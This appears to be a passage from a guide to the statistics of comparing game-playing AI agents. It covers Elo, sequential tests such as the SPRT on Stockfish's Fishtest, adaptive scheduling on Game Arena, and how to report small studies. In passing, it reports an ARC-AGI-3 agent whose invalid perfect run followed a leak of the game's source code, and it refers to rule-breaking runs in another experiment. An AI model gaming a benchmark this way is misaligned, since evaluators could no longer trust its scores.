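For two agents, we can calculate the rating difference from the win rate p as 400 log₁₀(p / (1 − p)). If agent A wins 12 of 20 games without draws, p is 0.6 and A's lead is 400 log₁₀(1.5), or about +70 Elo. The Wilson interval for the win rate is 39% to 78%, which converts to about −80 to +221 Elo, so A could be the weaker agent or far stronger. For evenly matched agents, narrowing the interval to ±10 Elo would take about 4,600 games.

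If A won all 20 games, its estimated lead would be infinite. Many rating programs therefore add a penalty that pulls extreme ratings towards the average.

### Stopping as soon as one agent leads

An evaluator might check the results after every few games and stop once the difference is significant at the 5% level. If the agents are equally good, each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck. With two equally spaced checks, the false-positive rate is 8% instead of 5%. It is 14% with five checks, 25% with twenty and 37% with a hundred. With no limit on the number of games, a false positive is certain to occur eventually.

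Playing until one agent is a fixed number of wins ahead has the same problem. In *Engine Testing*, a discussion among chess programmers, Pascutto objected that one player will always reach the required lead if the match goes on long enough. Even two identical agents will produce a lead of ten wins after an average of 100 games.

The rule works better when there is a real difference between the agents. If A wins 60% of games, stopping at a lead of three wins picks the wrong agent 23% of the time, and stopping at a lead of ten does so 2% of the time. The rule's main flaw is that it can never show that the agents are about equally good.

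### The sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), from the 1940s, allows a check after every game while keeping the error rates under control. For example, a developer might test whether a new agent is better than an old one as follows:

1. The developer chooses two hypotheses. Under H0, the agents are equally strong and the new one wins 50% of games. Under H1, the new one is 100 Elo stronger and wins 64%.
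2. The developer chooses the error rates, here a 5% chance of accepting H1 when H0 is true and a 5% chance of the reverse. These set the upper limit at ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 and the lower limit at −2.94.
3. After each game, the computer adds the logarithm of the result's probability under H1 divided by its probability under H0. A win adds ln(0.64 / 0.50) = 0.25, and a loss adds ln(0.36 / 0.50) = −0.33.
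4. The match ends when this sum, the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), reaches either limit. The upper limit means accepting H1, and the lower one means accepting H0.

Twelve straight wins would be enough to accept H1, and nine straight losses to accept H0. After 12 wins and 8 losses, the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) is only 0.33, so the match continues.

If either hypothesis is exactly true, this test takes about 70 games on average, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates would take about 133. TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* explains that no other test with these error rates needs fewer games on average.

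The test takes longest when the true Elo lead lies between the two hypothesized values. With a true lead of 50 Elo, it would take about 115 games on average, and some matches would run much longer. In *SPRT questions*, Blass quotes a test of the chess program Stockfish that was still undecided after 233,707 games, with a log-likelihood ratio (LLR) of 0.72.

Hypotheses that are very close together can also prolong a test with an obvious winner. Kaufman, in *sprt and margin of error*, complained that a match was still running when one program had 148 wins and the other 30. The hypotheses were about 6 points apart on a scale similar to Elo. Both predicted a nearly even match, so each win favoured H1 only slightly. Ignoring draws, a win added about 0.017 to the LLR, so a lead of 118 wins brought the total to only about 2.0.

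### How Fishtest tests changes to Stockfish

Stockfish's developers use a version of this test on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that plays each proposed change to the program against the current version. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes two stages. In the first, each side has 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move. Changes that pass go on to the second, which allows six times as much thinking time.

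The improvements are usually tiny. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists hypotheses of 0 and 2 Elo for Stockfish's short tests and 0.5 and 2.5 for its long ones. For most weaker programs, it suggests 0 and 10. Tests of simplifications use −1.75 and 0.25, because simpler code only has to avoid making the program noticeably weaker.

Fishtest plays games in pairs with the colours swapped, and the pair is the unit of analysis. A version can score 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points in a pair, so developers call this the pentanomial (five-outcome) model. An older version of Stockfish's *Creating my first test* gives these results for a simplification that passed the short test:

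| Points from the pair | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 96 | 4,151 | 10,323 | 4,312 | 122 |

The simplified version scored 50.3% over these 38,008 games, or about +1.9 Elo. The standard error of this lead is 1.3 Elo if we treat the games as independent, but 0.9 if we calculate it from the pairs, because swapping colours cancels most of the advantage that an opening gives one side. The variance is 54% lower, so it would take more than twice as many unpaired games to get the same precision. The simplification then passed the long test after another 91,232 games.

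The benefit of pairing depends on the openings. Laskos (2019), in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, found that pairing reduced variance by only 17%. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* now recommends openings that favour one side, which is probably why pairing helped much more in the later test.

The hypotheses specify how much stronger the new version is, but not how often each of the five pair results should occur. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, the program therefore estimates the frequencies that best fit the data under each hypothesis and uses them in the LLR. The program also expresses the hypotheses in normalised Elo, which measures a lead relative to the spread of results, so the expected length of a test depends only on the hypotheses, not on how many games end in draws.

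Rules for the developers provide some of the protection against false positives. They must not stop a standard test by hand, except to fix a critical bug very early. They should also try an idea no more than four or five times. A change with no effect has about a 5% chance of passing the short test, so the chance that at least one of five such attempts passes is 23%. Requiring the long test as well reduces this to about 1%.

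An SPRT shows which hypothesis fits the results better, but it does not give an unbiased estimate of the improvement. Changes that pass tend to have had lucky results, which is another form of the winner's curse. The Stockfish project therefore measures overall progress in separate matches with a fixed number of games, and the gain in those matches is usually smaller than the sum of the estimates for the individual changes.

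### Thirty-nine models and ten games

Game Arena, a platform run by Kaggle and Google DeepMind, faces a larger scheduling problem because new language models keep arriving. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform ranked 39 models over 147,015 episodes. The ten games include chess, checkers, poker, a bargaining game and two team games.

Every pair of models starts with a target number of episodes for each seating order. The target is 20 in most games, 40 in Four in a Row and Bargaining, and 100 in poker, where one episode is 100 hands. The scheduler runs about every four minutes. It fits a separate Bradley–Terry model for each game and calculates a confidence score for each pair that has played:

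q = Φ(estimated rating gap / standard error of the gap).

For example, a gap of 100 Elo with a standard error of 43 gives q = 0.99. Games against shared opponents also count because they help place both models on the same scale. Pairs that have not met start at q = 0.5.

Up to q = 0.95, the target stays at its starting value T. Above that, the scheduler computes x = (q − 0.95) / 0.05 and reduces the target to T × (1 − x³), rounded down. With T = 20, this gives:

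| Gap in standard errors | Confidence q | Target per seating order |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1.64 | up to 0.95 | 20 |
| 1.88 | 0.97 | 18 |
| 2.05 | 0.98 | 15 |
| 2.33 | 0.99 | 9 |
| 3.09 | 0.999 | 1 |

The scheduler checks the results repeatedly, which creates the optional-stopping problem described above. Unlike an SPRT, the rule has no guaranteed error rate, and Plomecka and colleagues treat q as a scheduling signal, not a calibrated probability. But the target falls gradually, and it rises again if later results reduce the confidence.

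In games where seating can matter, the scheduler plays both seating orders from the same seed. If only one of the two episodes exists, it schedules the other even when the pair has already reached its reduced target.

### How many episodes the scheduler saved

Playing every scheduled pair up to its full target would have taken 384,200 episodes. The scheduler avoided 61.7% of them and reduced the cost from an estimated $3.81 million to $1.44 million. Savings ranged from 50.5% in Bargaining to 72.7% in Four in a Row. Pairs within 40 Elo of each other played 95.6% of their target episodes, while pairs at least 500 Elo apart played 15.5%.

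The saving figure for all ten games is somewhat too high because of a counting error in the two team games. Each team has two copies of one model, and the scheduler counted one episode as four results, one for each pairing of opposing players. This pseudoreplication made the confidence scores too high and stopped some comparisons too early. The saving in the other eight games was 61.9%. Even if the scheduler had played every team-game pair to its full target, the total saving would still have been 53.3%.

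The saving also depends on the starting targets, which Plomecka and colleagues describe as operational settings rather than the result of a power calculation. Doubling the targets would increase the percentage saved without reducing the number of games played to produce the ranking. Reaching the target also doesn't settle a comparison, because forty games between two models, without draws or information from shared opponents, have 80% power to detect only gaps of about 165 Elo or more.

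Comparing the scheduler with a uniform tournament of the same size is therefore more informative. Plomecka and colleagues did this with an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played a full round-robin of 6,120 episodes. They replayed the scheduler on the recorded games 200 times, shuffling the order of each pair's games:

| | Adaptive scheduler | Uniform, same number of episodes |
|---|---|---|
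| Episodes used | 1,462 | 1,462 |
| Pairs in the same order as in the full tournament | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| The six closest pairs in the same order | 75.2% | 61.1% |
| Same top five | 100% | 54.5% |
| Typical rating error (Elo) | 36.2 | 34.1 |

The scheduler matched the full ranking more closely, though its ratings were slightly less accurate. Part of its advantage on close pairs is automatic, because it played those pairs to the full 40 games and so used the same direct results as the full ranking. It also put the second-ranked model first in 77.5% of the replays. This may not be a mistake, because the top two were only 6.7 Elo apart in the full tournament, with an interval from −62 to +67.

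The researchers compared the scheduler with a full round-robin of recorded games only in chess. For other conditions, they used simulations with known strengths. Among pairs with q above 0.95, the scheduler ordered 99.87% correctly. But the simulated strengths had a standard deviation of 220 Elo, so half of all pairs were more than about 210 Elo apart and easy to rank. With 30 models, the scheduler ordered 97.4% of all pairs correctly, compared with 98.1% for a full round-robin that used 3.5 times as many episodes. The simulated results were generated by Bradley–Terry-type models, so they did not test cases where a single strength describes an AI model poorly.

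### One leaderboard for ten games

To combine the games, Plomecka and colleagues fit a single Bradley–Terry model and weight each episode by one divided by the number of episodes in that game, so that every game has the same total weight. Without this weighting, poker's 29,932 episodes would count more than three times as much as the 8,838 in chess.

The 95% intervals come from 500 bootstrap samples, stratified by game and by ordered pair of models. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 Elo (416–432). Gemini 4 Argon has 361 (354–368) and Claude Fable 5.2 has 356 (349–364). The leaderboard separates 691 of the 741 pairs of models but only 11 of the 38 pairs with adjacent ranks, so even 147,015 episodes are too few to rank every model reliably.

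These intervals cover only sampling error. Eight models re-entered with an updated harness, and their ratings rose by 21 to 101 Elo between the first release and the November one. Ratings of models with unchanged harnesses moved by at most 27 Elo. Changing the harness can therefore shift a rating by much more than the roughly ±7 Elo in the table.

Gemini 4 Carbon's overall rating also obscures large differences between games. It comes first in six of its nine games and second in two, but last of 39 in Dots and Boxes. The overall ratings predict that it would win about 60% of games against Fable 5.2, while the Dots and Boxes ratings give it less than a 1% chance of winning that game.

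The schedule can change such a rating. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model and re-adding it as a newcomer. The three top models ended 61 to 71 Elo below their original ratings, and replacing random outcomes with expected scores hardly changed the drop. The simulated scheduler had given them a larger share of games against close opponents. A single rating cannot fit a model whose lead differs greatly between games, so the mix of games affects the result.

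The ranking is more robust at the top than further down. Plomecka and colleagues tried seven ways of combining the games, and six gave the same top four, while lower-ranked models moved by up to five places.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Even within one game, a single strength rating for each agent may not describe the results. Suppose that A wins 70% of its games against B, B wins 70% against C, and C wins 70% against A. Such non-transitive results can happen when each agent's style exploits one opponent's weakness. If every pair plays equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three agents the same rating and predicts 50% for each pair, an error of 20 percentage points.

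If some pairs play more games than others, the schedule determines the ranking. With 100 games between A and B and 20 for each of the other pairs, A finishes about 52 Elo above C, and B finishes about 52 below C. If B and C played the extra games instead, B would finish first. Playing more games under the same schedule would narrow the intervals, but the ranking would still depend on the schedule.

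When such a cycle leaves the three agents with equal ratings, an adaptive scheduler can also keep running games up to the limit as if the agents were closely matched, even though their direct results are already lopsided.

A cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, can appear by chance. Three identical agents that play an odd number of games per pair will produce one 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of match winners form a cycle. Some of the cycles that *Who is a Better Player* found among language models may therefore be luck. Evaluators can test this by comparing each pair's results with the predictions of a rating model that gives each agent a single strength. If all three matches in the cycle end 14–6, a chi-squared test gives p = 0.002, which is strong evidence against that model.

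### What a team with a few dozen games can use

A small team can copy Fishtest's mirrored pairs without any special software. It can also stop early if it chooses the rule in advance. For example, it could check after 20, 40 and 60 games and stop if p is below 0.022, a threshold strict enough to keep the overall false-positive rate at about 5%. If the team only needs to detect a large difference, it can also use an SPRT. With hypotheses of 0 and 200 Elo and 5% error rates, an SPRT takes about 20 games on average when either hypothesis is true, and about 35 if the true lead is near 100 Elo. Tests for gains of a few Elo, like Stockfish's, require too many games for a small team.

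*AdaStop* (2023) applies the same idea to agents that need separate training runs. It adds runs in groups and, after each group, compares the agents using permutation tests, which shuffle the agent labels on the scores to estimate how often chance would produce such a large difference. The method accounts for comparing several agents and checking repeatedly, and it does not assume normally distributed scores.

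Adaptive scheduling can also work on a small scale. Five agents form ten pairs, so a team that can run 60 games could play each pair four times and play the other 20 between the two leading agents. But it should not drop a pair too soon, because two equally good agents will produce a 4–0 result one time in eight. If the team uses several different games, it can give each one equal weight, as Game Arena does.

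An Elo rating adds nothing to the win rate when there are only two agents. With more agents but only a few games per pair, bootstrap intervals for the ratings are as unreliable as they are for other small samples. A table of each pair's wins and losses is then more useful, and it can show a possible cycle that a single column of ratings would hide.

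## How to report a comparison between agents

Readers can't judge even a well-designed comparison unless they know what it measured, how many independent results it contains and what happened to the games that failed. In 2020, Volz and Naujoks proposed a reporting standard for game-playing AI, under which researchers would describe the problem (including the agent's interface and time limits), the solution (including hardware, computing time and any built-in human knowledge of the game) and how they measure performance. The standard sets no minimum number of trials, since the right number depends on the variance of the results. Later guidance, mostly for language models, adds statistical advice.

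### A procedure for small studies

Together with the results in the earlier sections, this guidance leads to eight steps:

1. State the quantity that the study estimates, such as average points per game on new boards from the same generator, and the unit of replication.
2. Before the first game, fix the number of runs, the summary measure, the test, the smallest gap that matters and any rule for stopping early.
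3. Write down how crashes, timeouts and illegal moves will count, and which runs the study will exclude.
4. Give all agents the same fresh boards, and swap seats where seats matter.
5. Publish the score of every run, including failed ones, with its seed, software versions and cost.
6. For each agent, report n, the mean, the SD and a 95% interval.
7. For each comparison that a conclusion relies on, report the difference with its own interval.
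8. Give agents the same rank if the data do not settle their order.

A researcher who makes the choices in steps 2 and 3 after seeing the scores can often find a combination that favours one agent.

### What the score estimates

In *New Report* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions of a test, while generalized accuracy is performance on all questions of that kind. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If agents A and B from the five-board example are deterministic, A's lead of 34 to 27 on those five boards is certain, and the only uncertainty is about how they compare on other boards.

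An interval covers only the sources of variation that the study sampled. Volz and Naujoks list four for games: rematches, opponents, maps or levels, and different games. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* says that "the unit of resampling should follow the unit of variation." If a study is about new maps, its bootstrap has to resample maps.

Scores can vary for several reasons at once. For agents that operate computer software, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws scenarios with replacement, then configurations within each scenario, then repeated attempts within each configuration. In a game, these levels could be maps, opponents and rematches. Resampling only the rematches would make the confidence intervals much too narrow.

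*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the clustered standard error (SE), a formula from the social sciences. For each group of related results, the researcher adds up the deviations from the overall mean and squares the total. The researcher then sums these squares, takes the square root, and divides it by n, the number of results. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the SE from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

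Suppose a deterministic agent A plays each of the five boards twice. Treating its ten scores as independent gives an SE of 4.4 points, and the clustered formula gives 5.9. The correct value is still 6.6. The clustered formula gives a lower value because it in effect divides by the number of boards instead of one fewer, which hardly matters with 588 passages but does with five boards.

### Crashes, timeouts and illegal moves

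The treatment of a single failed game can decide a ranking. If agent A had crashed on board 3 instead of scoring 55, the averages would be:

| Rule for the crash | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 points | 23.0 | 27.0 |
| Leave out A's game | 28.8 | 27.0 |
| Leave out board 3 for both agents | 28.8 | 23.8 |

If an agent causes a crash, the game should still count, since a user would also get nothing from it. Leaving such games out favours agents that fail on difficult boards. If the evaluator's server caused the crash, replaying the same board is fairer, as long as someone identifies the cause from the logs without looking at the score. Scoring a crash as zero is sensible only if zero is the lowest possible score. If scores can be negative, an agent might do better by crashing than by playing badly.

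Timeouts count against the agent if the time limit is part of the task. After an illegal move, an evaluator can end the game as a loss, ask the agent again or play a random legal move. Ending the game tests knowledge of the rules as well as strategy, while the other two options put more weight on strategy. All three are defensible, but readers need to know which one the evaluator used and how often.

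Published benchmarks differ in how they handle failed or unfinished runs. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* reports that GameCraft-Bench, which tests whether agents can build games, gives a project that fails to launch a score of zero. ARC Prize, which runs the puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3, omitted one of Gemini 4 Carbon's results because the run had finished only 30 of 55 games. If every game counts equally, the 25 missing games could have moved the score by up to 45 points. Omitting the result was reasonable, but publishing the results of the 30 finished games with the lowest and highest possible totals would have been more informative.

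### Two tables for the same five boards

A typical results table would present the five-board comparison like this:

| Rank | Agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **A** | **34.0 ± 6.6** |
| 2 | B | 27.0 ± 5.1 |

The numbers are correct, but the table doesn't give n, say whether the plus-minus figures are SDs or SEs, or mention that the agents shared boards. A more informative version has only a few more cells:

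| Agent | Rank | Games finished | Mean | SD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–2 | 5 of 5 | 34.0 | 14.7 | 15.7 to 52.3 |
| B | 1–2 | 5 of 5 | 27.0 | 11.5 | 12.8 to 41.2 |
| A − B, same boards | | 5 pairs | 7.0 | 4.8 | 1.0 to 13.0 |

*Each agent played one game on each of five new boards. SDs are between boards, and intervals use the t-distribution. The agents' scores have a correlation of 0.96. Agents share a rank unless an exact sign-flip test gives p < 0.05; here p = 0.0625. The appendix lists all ten scores.*

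The correlation is Miller's suggestion. With it, readers can calculate the SE of the paired difference from the two agents' separate SEs.

The agents share a rank although the interval for their difference excludes zero. That interval assumes normally distributed differences, while the test that decides the ranks in this example does not. A team could have used a paired t-test to put A first only if it had planned that test, rather than switching to it after seeing p = 0.0625. Whichever test it used, the team could write that A led on all five boards, by seven points on average.

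### What three, five and twenty runs can support

The following figures are for two agents with normally distributed scores, equal SDs and separate boards. The last column gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible (at the 95% level) after no failures at all:

| Runs per agent | 95% interval for the difference | Gap detected 80% of the time | Misranking if the true gap is half an SD | Plausible failure rate after no failures |
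|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 2.3 SDs | 3.1 SDs | 27% | up to 63% |
| 5 | ± 1.5 SDs | 2.0 SDs | 21% | up to 45% |
| 20 | ± 0.6 SDs | 0.9 SDs | 6% | up to 14% |

With three runs, researchers can claim that an agent can do something it did at least once, such as finishing the game. They can also report an enormous gap between agents' scores, but they should not rank agents with similar scores or call an agent reliable.

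Five runs can establish a gap of about two standard deviations, or a smaller one if the agents share boards and their scores are highly correlated. They also give a rough idea of the spread, which helps in planning a larger study. Five games without a crash are weak evidence of stability, because an agent that crashes in 45% of its games has a 5% chance of completing five in a row.

With twenty runs per agent, a study can usually rank agents that are one SD apart and report success rates with useful intervals. It cannot reliably detect a gap of half an SD, which would take 63 runs per agent. These counts refer to independent runs of whatever the claim is about, so if the claim is about a training algorithm, twenty games with one trained network count as one run.

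Human baselines should also include the number of people tested. *GameWorld* gives success rates of 55.3% for a novice and 77.1% for an expert, but *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* points out that each figure comes from one person.

### Standard deviation or confidence interval

The standard deviation matters more to someone who will use the agent for a single game, and the confidence interval matters more for ranking agents. Arawjo prefers confidence intervals to standard errors, arguing that standard errors assume normality and encourage overconfident conclusions.

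Under the conference checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should label each error bar and state which source of variation it covers. They should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates. The SD and the interval measure different things, so a table should give both. If there is room for only one, the SD with n is more useful, because readers can calculate an approximate interval from it but cannot recover the SD from an interval if they don't know how it was constructed.

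### Mean or robust summary

The mean is the right summary when total points matter, as in a league, because an agent's long-run total is its mean times the number of games. A robust summary, such as the median or the interquartile mean, describes typical play better when a few extreme scores dominate the mean. In the five-board example, A leads by seven points on the mean but only two on the median (31 to 29), largely because the median doesn't depend on how far A's 42 and 55 lie above the middle.

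The studies of trained agents showed that rare scores make the mean unreliable in small samples, but that a robust summary can hide those scores. Researchers should therefore choose one of these measures before seeing the scores, report the other alongside it and publish the individual results.

### Significance test or estimated difference

A significance test gives a yes-or-no answer with a known false-positive rate, which is useful for assigning ranks and makes it harder to present luck as progress. But it doesn't measure the size of a difference. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) point out in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, that with thousands of questions even trivial differences become statistically significant. In small studies, readers mistake a non-significant result for proof that two agents are equal.

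A confidence interval for the difference avoids both problems. It also shows the result of the matching test, because a 95% interval excludes zero exactly when that test gives p < 0.05. The interval should be the main result, with the test used only for ranks.

Researchers can also use the interval to show that two agents are practically equal. Before the study, they choose the smallest gap that matters. They then check whether the whole interval lies within that gap in either direction. If only gaps of at least 15 points mattered, the paired interval of 1.0 to 13.0 would mean that A and B are practically equal, even though A is probably slightly better.

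Luettgau and colleagues recommend a different rule, which compares the agents' separate intervals. Under their rule, the agents differ if the intervals don't overlap, the result is inconclusive if they overlap partly, and the agents perform equally well if the wider interval contains the narrower one. The last conclusion doesn't follow, because if one agent's interval runs from 10 to 60 points and another's from 34 to 36, the first could be about 25 points better or worse than the second.

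*Don't Pass@k* (2025) also declares a difference only when two intervals do not overlap. This rule is stricter than necessary. For two equally precise, independent averages, it lowers the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.6%, but it requires about two-thirds more runs to reach 80% power.

### More runs or more games

As discussed earlier, new boards usually add more information than repeated games on old ones. Miller calculates how much repeating questions helps when their success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and asking it four times halves it. No number of repeats can reduce the variance by more than two-thirds, but adding more questions can.

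Miller also suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a three-point difference takes 969. The example assumes a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores. Miller writes that this reduces the variance of the difference by a third, but it actually halves the variance, so the correct number is 727.

The best argument for more runs is that some claims are about a fixed set of tasks. A company that wants an agent for one game does not need to know how the agent plays other games, and only repeated runs show whether it plays that one reliably.

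Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, show that the reliability of a comparison depends on whether the claim is about models or about fixed combinations of model and harness. They analysed 22 agent benchmarks and estimated reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models across harnesses, because some models do better in one harness and some in another.

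Testing each model on infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of these model rankings by at most 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one is projected to raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. These estimates are uncertain because each of the nine benchmarks used only two or three harnesses. But they suggest that a study ranking models by general game-playing ability should add games and harnesses before adding boards or repeats.

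### Sharing information between games

A study with many games may have only a few results for each. Luettgau and colleagues argue that t-tests are unreliable with fewer than 20 to 30 results per group, and that averaging results before analysis discards information about variation. They recommend hierarchical Bayesian models, which use an agent's results in all games to improve the estimate for each game.

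Partial pooling estimates an agent's win rate in one game by combining its observed rate in that game with its overall rate. Suppose an agent wins 50% of its matches overall but four of its five matches in one game (80%). Over five matches, luck gives the observed win rate a variance of about 500 squared percentage points. If the agent's true win rates in different games have an SD of 15 points, their variance is 225. Partial pooling then gives the observed 80% a weight of 225 / (225 + 500), or 31%, and estimates a win rate of 50 + 0.31 × 30, or about 59%. More matches in that game would move the estimate closer to the observed rate.

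Partial pooling reduces the winner's curse because it pulls lucky results towards the average. It also makes an agent's real strengths and weaknesses look smaller. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon's last place in Dots and Boxes would have looked less severe in a hierarchical analysis of only a few matches.

Critics also object that researchers have to choose a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible, made before seeing the data. Luettgau and colleagues answer that the prior is open to inspection, whereas the assumptions in other methods are often hidden. This is fair, but the prior can still strongly affect the result. With only two or three games, the data contain little information about how much an agent's ability varies between games, so the width of the interval depends mainly on the prior.

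*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared these models with three simpler methods. On an agent benchmark, the models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. This stability helps in small studies, but it does not prove that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior would also make them stable. A team that uses such a model should publish the prior and the unpooled averages next to its estimates.

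### Average, best-of-k or all-of-k success

Some benchmarks report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Bjarnason and colleagues give formulas for estimating them from m attempts at a task, of which c succeeded:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If an agent solves a level in 6 of 10 attempts, its single-attempt rate is 60%, its pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 97%, and its pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%. A benchmark score averages these values over all tasks.

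Counting the levels an agent solves at least once can rank agents in the opposite order from counting the levels it solves every time. Suppose that agent X has a 50% chance of solving each level on any attempt, while agent Y always solves half of the levels and never solves the rest. Both succeed in 50% of single attempts. With five attempts per level, X solves 97% of levels at least once, while Y solves 50%. But X solves only 3% of levels every time, while Y still solves 50%.

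Best-of-k success suits someone who can try repeatedly and recognise a good result, such as a developer with automatic tests. All-of-k success suits an agent that works unattended, where a single failure is harmful. The average is the best default because it describes a single attempt and is less noisy. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend publishing all three. *Don't Pass@k* objects that pass@k gives unstable rankings with few attempts, and uses Bayesian averages instead. With a uniform prior, its estimate for a task with c successes in m attempts is (c + 1) / (m + 2), which gives the same ranking as the plain average if every task has the same number of attempts. The gain in stability over pass@k therefore comes from averaging.

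### Why the best run misleads

For point scores, best-of-k is the score of the best run, which rises with the number of attempts. If the true mean and SD are 34 and 14.7 for A and 27 and 11.5 for B, and both agents' scores are normally distributed, A's best score in three games will average 46.4 and B's best in twenty will average 48.5. B would then seem better in a table that listed only the best scores.

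Giving every agent the same number of attempts removes the advantage that extra attempts give on best scores, but best scores still favor erratic agents. *Learn2Play Bench*, by Li and colleagues, reports both best and average scores. Qwen 3.8 Max beats Gemini 3.5 Flash on best scores (72.5 to 72.0) but loses on averages (51.1 to 52.2). The top human player also beats Claude Opus 5.5 on best scores but loses on averages (53.5 to 61.0). Experimenting in early games to learn the rules lowers a player's average, which is a reason to report the best score as well.

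The best run may also be invalid, as with the rule-breaking runs in the flight-delay experiment. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes an ARC-AGI-3 agent that achieved an invalid perfect run after the game's source code leaked. The agent's developer disclosed this and recommends reporting first attempts and their cost. Anyone who reports a best score should give k and the average next to it.

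### Putting different games on one scale

A benchmark that combines games has to convert their scores to a common scale, and the choice of conversion can determine the ranking. In this invented example, agent C is better at game 1 and agent D is better at game 2. The last two columns divide each score by a human reference score before averaging. The reference is 1,000 points in game 1, and in game 2 it is 40 points for a beginner or 100 for an expert.

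| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Average of raw points | Beginner reference in game 2 | Expert reference in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 800 | 20 | 410 | 0.650 | 0.500 |
| Agent D | 600 | 30 | 315 | 0.675 | 0.450 |

C ranks first on raw points because scores in game 1 are larger. D ranks first with the beginner reference and C with the expert reference, although neither agent has played differently. A game with a low reference score gets more weight because each point in it adds more to the average.

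Some benchmarks scale each game so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. With only C and D, the two tie. If a third agent enters and scores 0 in both games, D leads C by 0.875 to 0.833. If it instead scores 400 and 100, C leads D by 0.50 to 0.31. The order of C and D then depends on an agent that neither of them played.

Ranking the agents within each game gives every game the same weight but ignores the size of the gaps between their scores. Volz and Naujoks mention a video-game competition that converts ranks into points as in Formula 1. They advise benchmark designers to choose the set of tests deliberately, since any average contains hidden weights. With the geometric mean, the choice of reference scores doesn't affect the ranking, because dividing a game's scores by a different reference changes every agent's result by the same factor. It puts D first, but a single zero makes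 an agent's whole score zero.

Pooling results also implicitly gives more weight to groups with more results. Luettgau and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives a score of 78%, while averaging the two subject scores gives 65.5%.

No scaling method is correct for every purpose. Researchers should fix the references and weights in advance and publish raw scores for each game, so that readers can apply their own. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also recommends reporting results at several levels, because an agent can lead the overall ranking without being best in every scenario. If another reasonable scaling changes the agents' order, their overall ranking is unresolved, however many games they have played.

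### When a single run is enough

Running every candidate many times wastes money when most of them are clearly worse than the leader. For the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, one run per agent over 500 tasks is enough to detect a ten-point gap. A single run can therefore sometimes filter out the clearly weaker candidates.

The run-to-run SD has to come from earlier repeated runs of similar agents on the same benchmark, and it has to be small compared with the score differences that matter. With an SD of 1.5 points, two single runs must differ by about 4.2 points for the difference to be significant. For one game in the five-board example, where the SD is 13.2, they must differ by 37 points, which is more than either agent's average.

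The evaluator should also decide in advance how far behind the leader an agent can score and still be kept, and should widen that cut-off when there are more candidates. With ten agents and an SD of 1.5 points in each agent's score, keeping every agent within 5.4 points of the leader retains the truly best agent at least 95% of the time. Keeping only the top scorer does not guarantee this, because the best agent may have had an unlucky run.

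The agents that pass screening then need a full comparison on new boards. This comparison should exclude their screening scores, which tend to be too high because selection favors agents that got lucky (the winner's curse). A published table should label single-run results as screening results and should not rank the eliminated agents against each other.
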